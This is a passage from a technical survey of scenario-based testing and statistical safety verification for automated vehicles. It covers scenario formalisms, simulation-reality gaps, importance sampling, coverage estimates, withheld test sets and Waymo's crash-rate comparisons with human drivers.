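Parameters may also depend on each other. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck round a bend, so the truck must be further along the lane than the car. If a program drew both positions at random from the same 100 m of road, half of its scenarios would have the truck behind the car. The definition of a logical scenario allows such conditions, but *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners did not adopt them and the industry standard left them out.

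The abstract scenario is a newer, fourth level between functional and logical scenarios. It uses a formal language to state relations, such as "the truck stays ahead of the car in the same lane", and a program searches for values that satisfy them. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists all four levels.

Neurohr and colleagues also point out that "concrete" can refer either to the settings before a test or to everything that happened during it. The settings determine when the pedestrian starts and stops, but the car under test controls its own path, so the same settings can lead to different results.

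### A scenario test needs a pass criterion

Even with every value filled in, a scenario is not yet a test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) cites the definition in the forerunner of ISO 21448, where a test case is a scenario together with criteria for passing or failing. For the hesitating pedestrian, Fremont and colleagues required the distance between car and pedestrian to stay above 2.5 m throughout, or

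G (dist > 2.5 m)

This rule is an outcome, written in the same notation as the earlier distance rule. The distance was measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper and 0.95 m from the side. Ignoring the pedestrian's own width, the rule requires 0.4 m of clearance in front but 1.55 m at the side. The plan was to measure between surfaces in future. Like a limit on collisions, the rule needs a second criterion, such as finishing the turn, to make a complete test.

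The team ran 1,294 concrete scenarios in a simulator, and about 2% broke the rule. They then chose seven for a test track, where a real car met a dummy on a motorised platform. The car used Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from January 2019. Of eight runs with settings that had failed in simulation, five broke the rule, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of 15 runs with settings that had passed in simulation, 14 also passed on the track. The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, which are slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. At that pace, all 1,294 scenarios would have taken about 52 half-days of driving.

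Individual results were much less predictable. In four runs with the concrete settings in the table, the closest distances were 2.06 m, 2.24 m, 4.02 m and 6.19 m, and the first was the collision. In another case the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, although the simulation had predicted 5.85 m. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, even with the same settings.

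Fremont and colleagues attribute one of the six unsafe track runs, the collision, to the detector, which lost the dummy for at least a second. They attribute another to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and the remaining four to the planning software, which kept switching between waiting and overtaking. Testing the detector alone would have missed the causes of the other five. The sample is small and the software is old, but these results are a good reason to test the whole car.

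A pass criterion can also concern an output, such as a request for full braking within 0.3 s, but for a whole car it usually concerns an outcome. In *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. The measures reported include collisions, completed manoeuvres, human interventions and comfort, most of which are outcomes in the broad sense. A scenario-based specification is therefore often a set of outcome requirements, each tied to a described situation.

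### Writing scenarios for a simulator

Fremont and colleagues wrote the hesitating pedestrian in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe how it works. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the people and vehicles in them behave. For example, this line adds a second car:

`Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))`

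The car appears 20 to 40 m ahead of the viewer and up to 10 m to either side. By default, it faces along the road. Each run of the program produces a different scene that fits the description. About 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic.

A scenario writer can start with something general, such as a car on a road, and add conditions, or start with a single failure and vary some of its values to help find the cause. Scenic can also produce training data. In one experiment, a network that detects cars did badly when one car partly hid another. Replacing some of its training images with images of overlapping cars, without enlarging the set, made the network much better on such images and no worse on the original test set.

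The industry standard is OpenSCENARIO, from the automotive standards association ASAM. It has two forms. OpenSCENARIO XML gives a simulator instructions, such as to start the pedestrian after 10.54 s. It began with concrete scenarios, and version 1.1 added ranges of values. It suits a team that knows which manoeuvre it wants to test and needs to vary the numbers. OpenSCENARIO DSL, published in 2022, is mainly for abstract scenarios, in which the author states what has to be true and the software finds ways to bring it about. This suits a team that wants many different versions of a situation, but it makes the software's search harder.

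### Where scenarios come from

The practitioners who spoke to Song and colleagues take scenarios from standards, expert knowledge and recorded driving, and also generate new ones. According to *PlannerForge* (2026), engineers then usually store the scenarios in a database, select some, run the tests and assess the vehicle.

*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how engineers find concrete scenarios in a recorded drive and assign each one to a logical scenario whose ranges contain it. For example, a recording of someone who walked 5 m and then hesitated for 2 s could fit the logical scenario in the table above. If the person hesitated for 5 s instead, the recording would not fit, and the engineers would have to widen the range or create a new logical scenario. Recordings show how people really behave, but they contain few emergencies.

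Crash records contain many more emergencies, but nearly all of them involve human drivers. An automated car can fail in ways that people rarely do. In the test-track collision, the car braked and then repeatedly edged forward while the dummy hesitated in front of it, a sequence that few crash reports are likely to describe.

Menzel and colleagues describe the usual process of hazard analysis, in which experts combine an operating situation with a malfunction and rate the resulting hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could still prevent it. This can reveal dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but only if the experts think of them.

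Automated search depends less on imagination. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to failing and uses the result to choose the next one. It can find combinations that nobody would have considered, but one practitioner warned that such scenarios can be unrealistic. For example, no car travelling at 50 km/h could stop for a pedestrian who appeared 5 m ahead, so a collision there is not evidence of a software fault. The interviewees knew of no established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough situations. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the research team, so other companies may have one.

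### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The braking car provides examples of all four combinations.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A child steps out 25 m ahead on a dry road | The same child steps out on a wet road |
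| **Unknown** | A child carries an umbrella, and the car would stop, but nobody has tried it | A child wears a coat that the detector never recognises |

Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car, making it drive more slowly in the rain, or excluding rain from its operational design domain. They have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios. Finding one at first makes the car's known record look worse because it adds a danger that was previously unknown. After a repair, engineers can count the scenario as known and safe until a software update requires another test.

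A named scenario may not belong in a single cell. In simulation, the hesitating-pedestrian scenario was safe for about 98% of the sampled values and unsafe for the rest. Recording it only as "tested" would hide that difference. The number of unsafe scenarios that remain unknown has to be estimated statistically, because nobody can count them directly.

### Revising requirements after a failure

Bennaceur and colleagues ran the simulated braking experiments as part of a method called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). In this method, engineers re-examine D, S and R together after each failure, because finding an unsafe scenario does not by itself show what to change.

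Engineers begin with a grammar, a set of rules for combining an actor, an environment and a behaviour into a valid scenario. One result might be a child in fog who crosses from the left. A program runs many such scenarios in a simulator and recombines the ones that lead to a collision, late braking or needless braking to search for more failures. The engineers discard failures outside the intended conditions and group the rest by what prevented the car from meeting the requirement. In the experiments, the car failed because pedestrians were small or blended into the background, or because of fog.

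They can then change S (for example, by retraining the detector), make R more precise, or state a missing assumption in D. Bennaceur and colleagues retrained their detector with 1,000 labelled images of children. In clear weather, collisions in the scenarios that had always failed fell from 100% to 0%, and in 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100%. Retraining with only 50 examples of failures barely helped. An earlier change to the network and its thresholds had made the detector miss fewer children but increased needless braking, which a test that counted only collisions would not have shown.

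The improvement is large, but the evidence for the method is limited. The study does not compare REAL with another process, and any competent team that saw its car hit children might have added pictures of children. The original fog experiment also had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the repeat had the same number, a car that still failed in a quarter of such encounters would have had a 24% chance of passing all five.

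Changing D or R also carries a risk that retraining does not, because a team can make almost any failure disappear on paper by excluding the conditions in which it happened. Excluding fog protects pedestrians only if the car can recognise fog and stop driving itself. Bennaceur and colleagues leave such decisions to stakeholders and engineers, but their study included no outside stakeholders, so it provides no evidence of how those stakeholders would decide.

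### Keeping scenarios under version control

If requirements and scenarios keep changing, engineers need a record of which version of the car passed which version of a test. Suppose a team extends the pedestrian's hesitation from 1–3 s to 1–5 s and the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%. Without a record of the change, the car would seem to have become worse.

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes storing scenarios as structured files that developers can review, reuse and track across versions, as programmers do with code. It focuses mainly on drones. Most scenario languages suit roads, where lanes and traffic rules limit what can happen, but a drone must also cope with gusts and weak satellite signals. Each file therefore records the drone's goal, its surroundings, the other people and vehicles present, and the conditions meant to challenge it.

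A language model helps draft the file and translates it into commands for a particular simulator. The simulator logs the drone's behaviour alongside the changing conditions. In one example, a drone searching for a missing person in a canyon loses its target near dense trees, just as the wind rises and the satellite signal weakens. The language model suggests a cause and proposes follow-up scenarios, such as stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal. Running these separately could show which condition mattered.

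Agrawal and colleagues present an early design without experimental results. They say automating this work could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%, but the figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners, not measurements. They also warn that a language model may give a confident but wrong explanation of a failure that had several causes. They would therefore require every explanation to cite specific events and times in the log, so that a developer can check it before anyone changes the drone or the scenario.

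## How much can a finite set of scenarios show?

A team can't run every concrete scenario allowed by the parameter ranges in its written scenarios. Suppose a pedestrian-crossing scenario has ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian's clothing, and engineers pick five values for each. That makes 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, concrete scenarios. Running them one after another at one minute each would take more than 18 years.

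### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing shortens the list by covering only small combinations of values. In pairwise testing, every value of each parameter has to appear at least once with every value of each other parameter. Two parameters with five values form 25 pairs, and one scenario contains only one of those pairs, so the suite needs at least 25 scenarios. (Exactly 25 are enough for up to six parameters, and ten parameters need somewhat more.)

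This works well if most failures depend on one or two values. But suppose the car misses a pedestrian only when it is dusk, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat. Ten parameters with five values each give 15,000 combinations of three values, and each scenario contains 120 of them. A suite of 50 scenarios, which is enough to cover every pair, contains at most 6,000 of these combinations, or 40%, so it could easily miss the dangerous one. It also doesn't test anything between the five values chosen for each parameter.

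A pairwise suite is a poor basis for estimating how often a car fails, because rare and common values appear in it about equally often. If snow is one of five kinds of weather, it appears in roughly a fifth of the scenarios, even for a city where it snows two days a year.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Engineers who want to repair a car look for as many different failures as possible. Adversarial search, which uses each result to choose the next scenario, is good at finding them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes such a search for lane-keeping software. It combines and alters the roads on which the car strayed furthest from the centre of the lane, and adds some random roads for variety.

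The share of failures in such a search depends heavily on the search program. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) looked for patterns of noisy spots that, when added to a small wheeled robot's camera images, would make it leave its track. With an unguided search, a median of 54% of the patterns succeeded. When the search concentrated on the parts of the image that most influence steering, the median rose to 70%. The robot was the same in both cases, so neither number is its failure rate. Similarly, the 2% of simulated hesitating-pedestrian scenarios that broke Fremont and colleagues' distance rule is not a rate for real streets, because it depends on the ranges they chose for the scenarios.

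Importance sampling lets engineers concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate a rate. They make these situations common in the tests, then weight each failure to undo the exaggeration. If p(x) is the natural frequency of scenario x and q(x) is its frequency in the tests, the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it doesn't.

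Suppose a child steps out from behind a van in one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and engineers include this situation in one simulated encounter in ten (10⁻¹). Each failure in it then has a weight of 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹ = 10⁻³. If the car fails 50 times in 1,000 runs, always in this situation, the estimate is

50 × 10⁻³ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

per encounter, or one failure in 20,000. The situation came up in about 100 runs and the car failed in half of them, which leads to the same answer, since half of 10⁻⁴ is 5 × 10⁻⁵. At natural frequencies, engineers would have needed about a million runs to see 50 failures.

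With 50 failures, the estimate has a random uncertainty of a little over a quarter in either direction. An error in the assumed frequency can distort the estimate much more. If children actually step out in three encounters in 10,000 rather than one, every weight is three times too small and the true rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, three times the estimate. More runs don't reduce this error.

The other 900 or so runs produced no failures, but a single failure among them would have had a weight of about 1.1 and raised the estimate to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, more than 20 times as high. So 5 × 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable estimate of what this one situation contributes to the car's overall failure rate, but a poor estimate of the overall rate.

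### Situations nobody listed

Importance sampling can't correct for a situation that engineers left out, because the program never draws it. They can, however, estimate how much is missing from a log of real driving. Suppose they sort 1,000 logged pedestrian encounters into types, and 40 of the encounters belong to types that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is

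40/1,000 = 4%

This works because the next encounter on the road is in nearly the same position as one removed at random from the log. If one is removed, the chance that its type does not appear among the remaining 999 is exactly 40 in 1,000, so the next encounter has about the same chance of being a new type. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen, and *STADS* applies it to software tests.

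A new type of encounter may be harmless. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no test has exposed an error, the estimated chance of meeting a new type is an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. The estimate doesn't identify the missing types or measure how much harm they could do.

The method assumes that the encounters are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Encounters on one street in one afternoon are likely to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 from different days. A change of context breaks the second assumption. If the log covers a summer and it then begins to snow, the next encounter comes from a different distribution, and the chance of a new type could be far above 4%. Moving to another city can have the same effect. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) compared about 120 hours of recorded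 driving from Boston with a similar amount from Singapore. The Singapore recordings contained more kinds of situation overall, while the Boston ones had more vehicles driving ahead and more approaches to crossings.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. It would be 100% if they treated every encounter as unique and zero if they put all encounters into one type. This problem affects any claim that a set of scenarios is complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) sorted recorded driving into ten categories and found that about 75% of moments belonged to at least one. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised this to 100% but told engineers little about what happens in those moments.

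In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to group recorded motorway scenarios into categories. They then add an imaginary unseen category, assume how common it is, and calculate how much data engineers would need to be fairly sure of having seen every category. Considering the imaginary category alone, if it makes up one scenario in 1,000, about 3,000 independent recordings give a 95% chance of including it at least once. If it makes up one in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000. The method can therefore support a claim that no category above a certain frequency is missing, but engineers have to choose that frequency. Roßberg and colleagues also note that finer categories group the scenarios better but require more data.

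Simulated traffic can lack whole types of situation too. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared scenes from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with recordings from real streets. Some arrangements of vehicles in the recordings were missing from the simulated scenes. Scenes of one car simply following another made up 42.3% of the simulated set and 31.8% of the recorded one.

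### An operational design domain with probabilities

To use importance sampling, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes including these frequencies in the description of the operational design domain. Engineers list what can occur in the domain, divide each item's properties into classes, and assign probabilities to combinations of these classes. Testers then draw their tests from this model.

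A full table of probabilities for ten parameters with five values each would have 9,765,625 entries, too many to manage. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the overall frequency of each value, 50 numbers in this case, and simple descriptions of how parameters depend on each other. In his main example, automatic trains, high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves, and snow falls only when it is cold. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. To create a test, a program first draws a class, such as "fast", and then an exact value within it, such as 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150.

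Wiesbrock suggests that this model can be the requirements document. The customer and the builder agree on the model and attach a rate to it. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the model is D with probabilities, and the rate belongs to R. The model also fixes the mix of conditions. That mix can decide whether a system passes, as it did for the car in the drier and rainier cities. In Wiesbrock's example, a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with the numbers reversed. Once the customer and the builder agree on a mix, testers can reweight old results to match it.

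Engineers can also use the model to calculate in advance how many tests they need. Suppose the customer will accept failure in at most 1% of cases and the builder expects 0.5%. By Wiesbrock's formula, about 3,130 tests would leave a 5% chance of rejecting a system that fails in 0.5% of cases and a 5% chance of accepting one that fails in 1%. If the limit were one failure in a million and the builder again expected half that rate, they would need more than 31 million tests, which is practical only in simulation.

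An average over the whole model can hide unequal results. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, even though the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. As with wet and dry roads, the limit has to apply to each group separately, and testers then draw a separate set of tests for each.

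### Who checks the model?

If the model is the requirement, a mistake in the model is a mistake in the requirement. Wiesbrock recommends that future users confirm that the model is complete and representative, and that engineers help them by showing simple animations of sampled cases. A train driver would probably notice if the model had no level crossings. But few users could say whether a person appears on the track in fog in 0.3% or 0.6% of trips, and that difference would double the estimated rate of failures in fog.

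Official statistics and research institutes provide some frequencies. Where there is no data, Wiesbrock suggests using theoretical distributions, which are least reliable for rare combinations. Dependencies are also easy to leave out. To keep his railway example simple, he omits the fact that cars usually slow down near a crossing, which would matter a great deal in estimating collisions there.

The builder shouldn't have the final say over the model of operating conditions, because a model with little fog and few pedestrians makes the test easier to pass. It would be better for users to check what the model contains and for an independent assessor to compare the model's frequencies with logs that the builder did not select. The assessor could also look for logged situations that have zero probability in the model, and repeat the comparison when the system moves to a new region.

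Some early evidence supports the approach. Wiesbrock reports that in his group's earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough statistical models gave much better estimates than combinatorial tests. The next steps he lists are a detailed trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

### When simulation and reality disagree

Nearly all of these methods need more runs than a test track can provide, so their results depend on the simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, where the car passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. They reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement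 rates (how often the system gives up control or a person takes over). Far more compared sensor data or the car's path, which can match quite well even when the pass/fail results differ.

One of the more direct comparisons of simulated and real tests is *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). The researchers drove a small model car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the same tests in a simulated copy. The car used either modular software, with separate parts for detection, planning and control, or an end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a computer adds virtual obstacles to its sensor data. Simulation and reality gave different results in three of six combinations of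 software and setting.

| Software and setting | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the other three combinations, the car did not fail in any kind of test. When the team gave the modular software the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track, so the failures had come from detection errors that the simulator did not reproduce. These are small numbers from a model car, but a safety margin alone can't correct a simulator that is wrong in both directions.

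Sohail and colleagues tested 60 of their noise patterns on the physical robot and ran each one twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Robot failed | Robot stayed on track |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation predicted failure** | 58 | 3 |
| **Simulation predicted no failure** | 28 | 31 |

Simulated failures were reliable warnings, since 95% of them also happened in reality. But the real robot failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulated one passed, so a simulated pass was weak evidence of a real one. Some of this disagreement came from the tracks rather than the simulator, because the real track was U-shaped with tighter turns and the simulated one was a large oval. The 120 comparisons also contain only 60 independent patterns.

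If a simulator exposes only two thirds of real failures, as this one did, and raises no false alarms, the earlier estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ should be raised to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. The fraction may differ for another vehicle, so engineers need to run their own paired tests.

Results also differ between simulators. Sorokin and colleagues tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators and found that only 47% of the failures from single-simulator searches recurred across simulators. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%. Requiring agreement filters out some errors specific to one simulator, but two simulators can have the same error. Simpler simulators allow more tests but don't necessarily reveal more failures. In *SimFusion* (2026), a search in a low-fidelity simulator ran the most tests and found the fewest failures.

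Engineers can improve a simulator by adjusting it to real measurements. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites an experiment by Kadian and others in which nine navigation programs drove a robot through a laboratory and a simulated copy of it. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was only 0.18, and the simulator reversed the ranking of nine of the 36 pairs of programs. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

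A simulator can be accurate for one measure and wrong for another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found that measures of a manoeuvre's geometry carried over directly to a real vehicle, but the speed of rotation needed a correction because the real vehicle reached 5.6 m/s and the simulated one 12.8 m/s. The simulated suspension also seemed too stiff. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot arm for removing space debris whose requirements also looked satisfactory in simulation but did not fully allow for the limits of physical hardware.

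A practitioner told Song and colleagues that a learned model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for a vehicle's smaller computer. A simulation that runs the original model therefore tests slightly different software from what the vehicle runs.

### Published and withheld scenarios

If developers know the exact test scenarios, they can raise a car's score by more than they improve its safety. For example, they could train the detector on pictures of the test mannequin, or adjust the braking until the car just passes at the published distances. The car is then over-fitted to the test, so its score no longer reflects how it performs in similar situations.

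Choosing a version by its score on a fixed set of scenarios can inflate that score, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its software on the same 100 scenarios and keeps the best. If every version has a true pass rate of 90% on such scenarios and failures occur at random, the best version will score about 95% by luck. On 100 new scenarios from the same domain, it would average 90%.

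An assessor can detect overfitting to the published scenarios by also testing on withheld ones, which come from the same domain but which the developers never see. If a car passes 98 of 100 published scenarios but only 85 of 100 withheld ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator needs similar protection. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train the driving software or calibrate the simulator.

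Withheld scenarios become a less reliable test with reuse. If developers learn which ones their car failed, they will repair those failures, and the next score will overstate how well the car handles other scenarios. To limit this, the assessor can report only totals, cap the number of attempts and replace scenarios after use. These precautions make the test more trustworthy but less useful for repairs, so developers still need a published set to work with.

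Builders can also reasonably object to secret requirements. As a compromise, the assessor can publish a probability model and withhold only the scenarios drawn from it. Builders then know which conditions the car must handle and how common each is, but can't prepare for individual tests. Some of the withheld scenarios should come from recent driving logs and some should run on a track, since tests drawn from the model and run in the same simulator would share the faults of both.

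## How much operation does it take to verify an outcome?

Even withheld scenarios test a car only against someone's description of the street. Real operation provides the most direct evidence about an outcome, but the events that matter most are rare, so collecting enough evidence can take a great deal of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has driven n kilometres without touching a pedestrian, and its chance of doing so in any one kilometre is p. If the kilometres are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put an upper limit on p, statisticians look for the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

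(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

The example car may touch at most one pedestrian per 10 million km, so its builder needs 30 million km without a contact to verify this. One contact raises that to about 47 million km, and two raise it to about 63 million. The requirement also applies separately to wet and dry roads. If a tenth of the driving is on wet roads, the builder needs about 300 million km in total to get 30 million km on wet roads.

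Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, it has to cover

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

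Even a car safer than human drivers can fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. The chance of passing is 5% for a car exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one twice as safe, and 74% for one ten times as safe.

The largest fleet, Waymo's, can now drive such distances, which Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) called infeasible in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Waymo's driverless total rose from 220.6 million miles in its March 2026 data to 271.3 million in its June data, and at that pace 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But someone has to decide that a company's cars may drive before the company can run a fleet that large, so the first decision has to rest on other evidence.

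### Rates depend on the mix of driving

Suppose an automated car has one event per million km on motorways and 10 per million km in cities. Its builder tests it with 90% of the distance on motorways:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

Customers then drive half their distance in cities:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

The rate has almost tripled without any change to the car. More testing of the same kind would not have revealed this risk. In 10 million test kilometres the car would have about 19 events, which would put the rate below 2.8 per million kilometres with 95% confidence. That limit accounts for chance but not for a different mix of roads.

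If the builder recorded the type of road for each event and each kilometre, engineers can recalculate the rate for the new mix of roads. The result will be rough, because the city rate is based on only 10 events in 1 million km, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per million km.

### Waymo's driverless record

The largest body of outcome evidence on automated driving comes from Waymo's taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the taxis' crashes up to June 2026 with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

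| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

(Some of the counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are Poisson calculations on the counts and treat the human rate as exact.)

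Chance can't explain reductions of this size. Seven injured pedestrians in 437 million km is about 0.16 per 10 million km, well below the example car's limit of one, although that limit also counts harmless contacts. But the intervals cover only the randomness in Waymo's own crashes, and decisions about whom to compare with and what to count can shift the results more than that randomness does.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the crashes that met that test, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of such crashes was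 68% below the human rate for police-reported crashes (95% interval 60–75%). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81% (68–89%). Seven of the 64 reports did not make clear whether anyone was hurt. Counting unclear cases as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the injury-crash reduction to about 75%.

### Comparators and missing reports

In both analyses, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the figures for San Francisco differ greatly. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, in the IIHS analysis, put it at 1.27. Their comparison covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the busy streets where its taxis work. Waymo also adds unreported crashes. Its injury crash rate in the city is 90% lower than the human rate by its own figures and 76% lower by IIHS's. For all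 police-reportable crashes, the IIHS figure is only 35%.

Weighting the human benchmark by location is better, because a taxi that drives mostly downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. It also means the benchmark changes with where the taxis drive. Between the March and June releases, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes fell from 3.91 to 3.77 per million miles, probably because its taxis expanded into places where people crash less. The mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

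The correction for missing reports is less certain. Both analyses cite a US government estimate that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Companies with automated cars have to report even minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for a 32% shortfall. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

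Even an event that seems objective can mean different things in the two groups. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 791 crashes in the federal data after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which its crash partner did. Fleets tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, and a damaged sensor may be enough to prevent that. Using towing as a sign of a severe crash would therefore make automated cars look worse.

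Driverless cars' injury figures look better partly because the cars are often empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in IIHS's sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury. This is a good reason to think the safety benefit is real, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

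Both analyses compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That comparison suits a city deciding whether robotaxis would improve its streets. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive taxi driver needs a different comparator, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. Regulators face a similar choice of comparator when they set legal standards. The results also apply only to the roads in the data, which exclude motorways and had hardly any snow. The cars drive only on streets that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

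### Other people's actions

In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Under a rule that counts crashes regardless of fault, this is a fatal crash for Waymo. One death raises the mileage needed for verification from 275 million to about 435 million.

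Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Whether the mileage is enough could depend on which human rate is used for comparison. Kalra and Paddock's rate counts deaths on all US roads. In IIHS's data for city streets, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. To show a significantly lower rate than that, a fleet would need about 215 million miles with one fatal crash, or about 286 million with two. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore be enough with one fatal crash but not with two.

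Counting every crash avoids having to judge which ones the automated car caused, although counting only those would seem fairer. Teoh and colleagues relied on the operator's descriptions to judge that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to read such descriptions, and the model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Human readers may be harder to mislead.

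That rule still misses some effects of the car on its surroundings. If a taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out, because nobody touched the taxi. (Police data on human drivers omit such cases too.)

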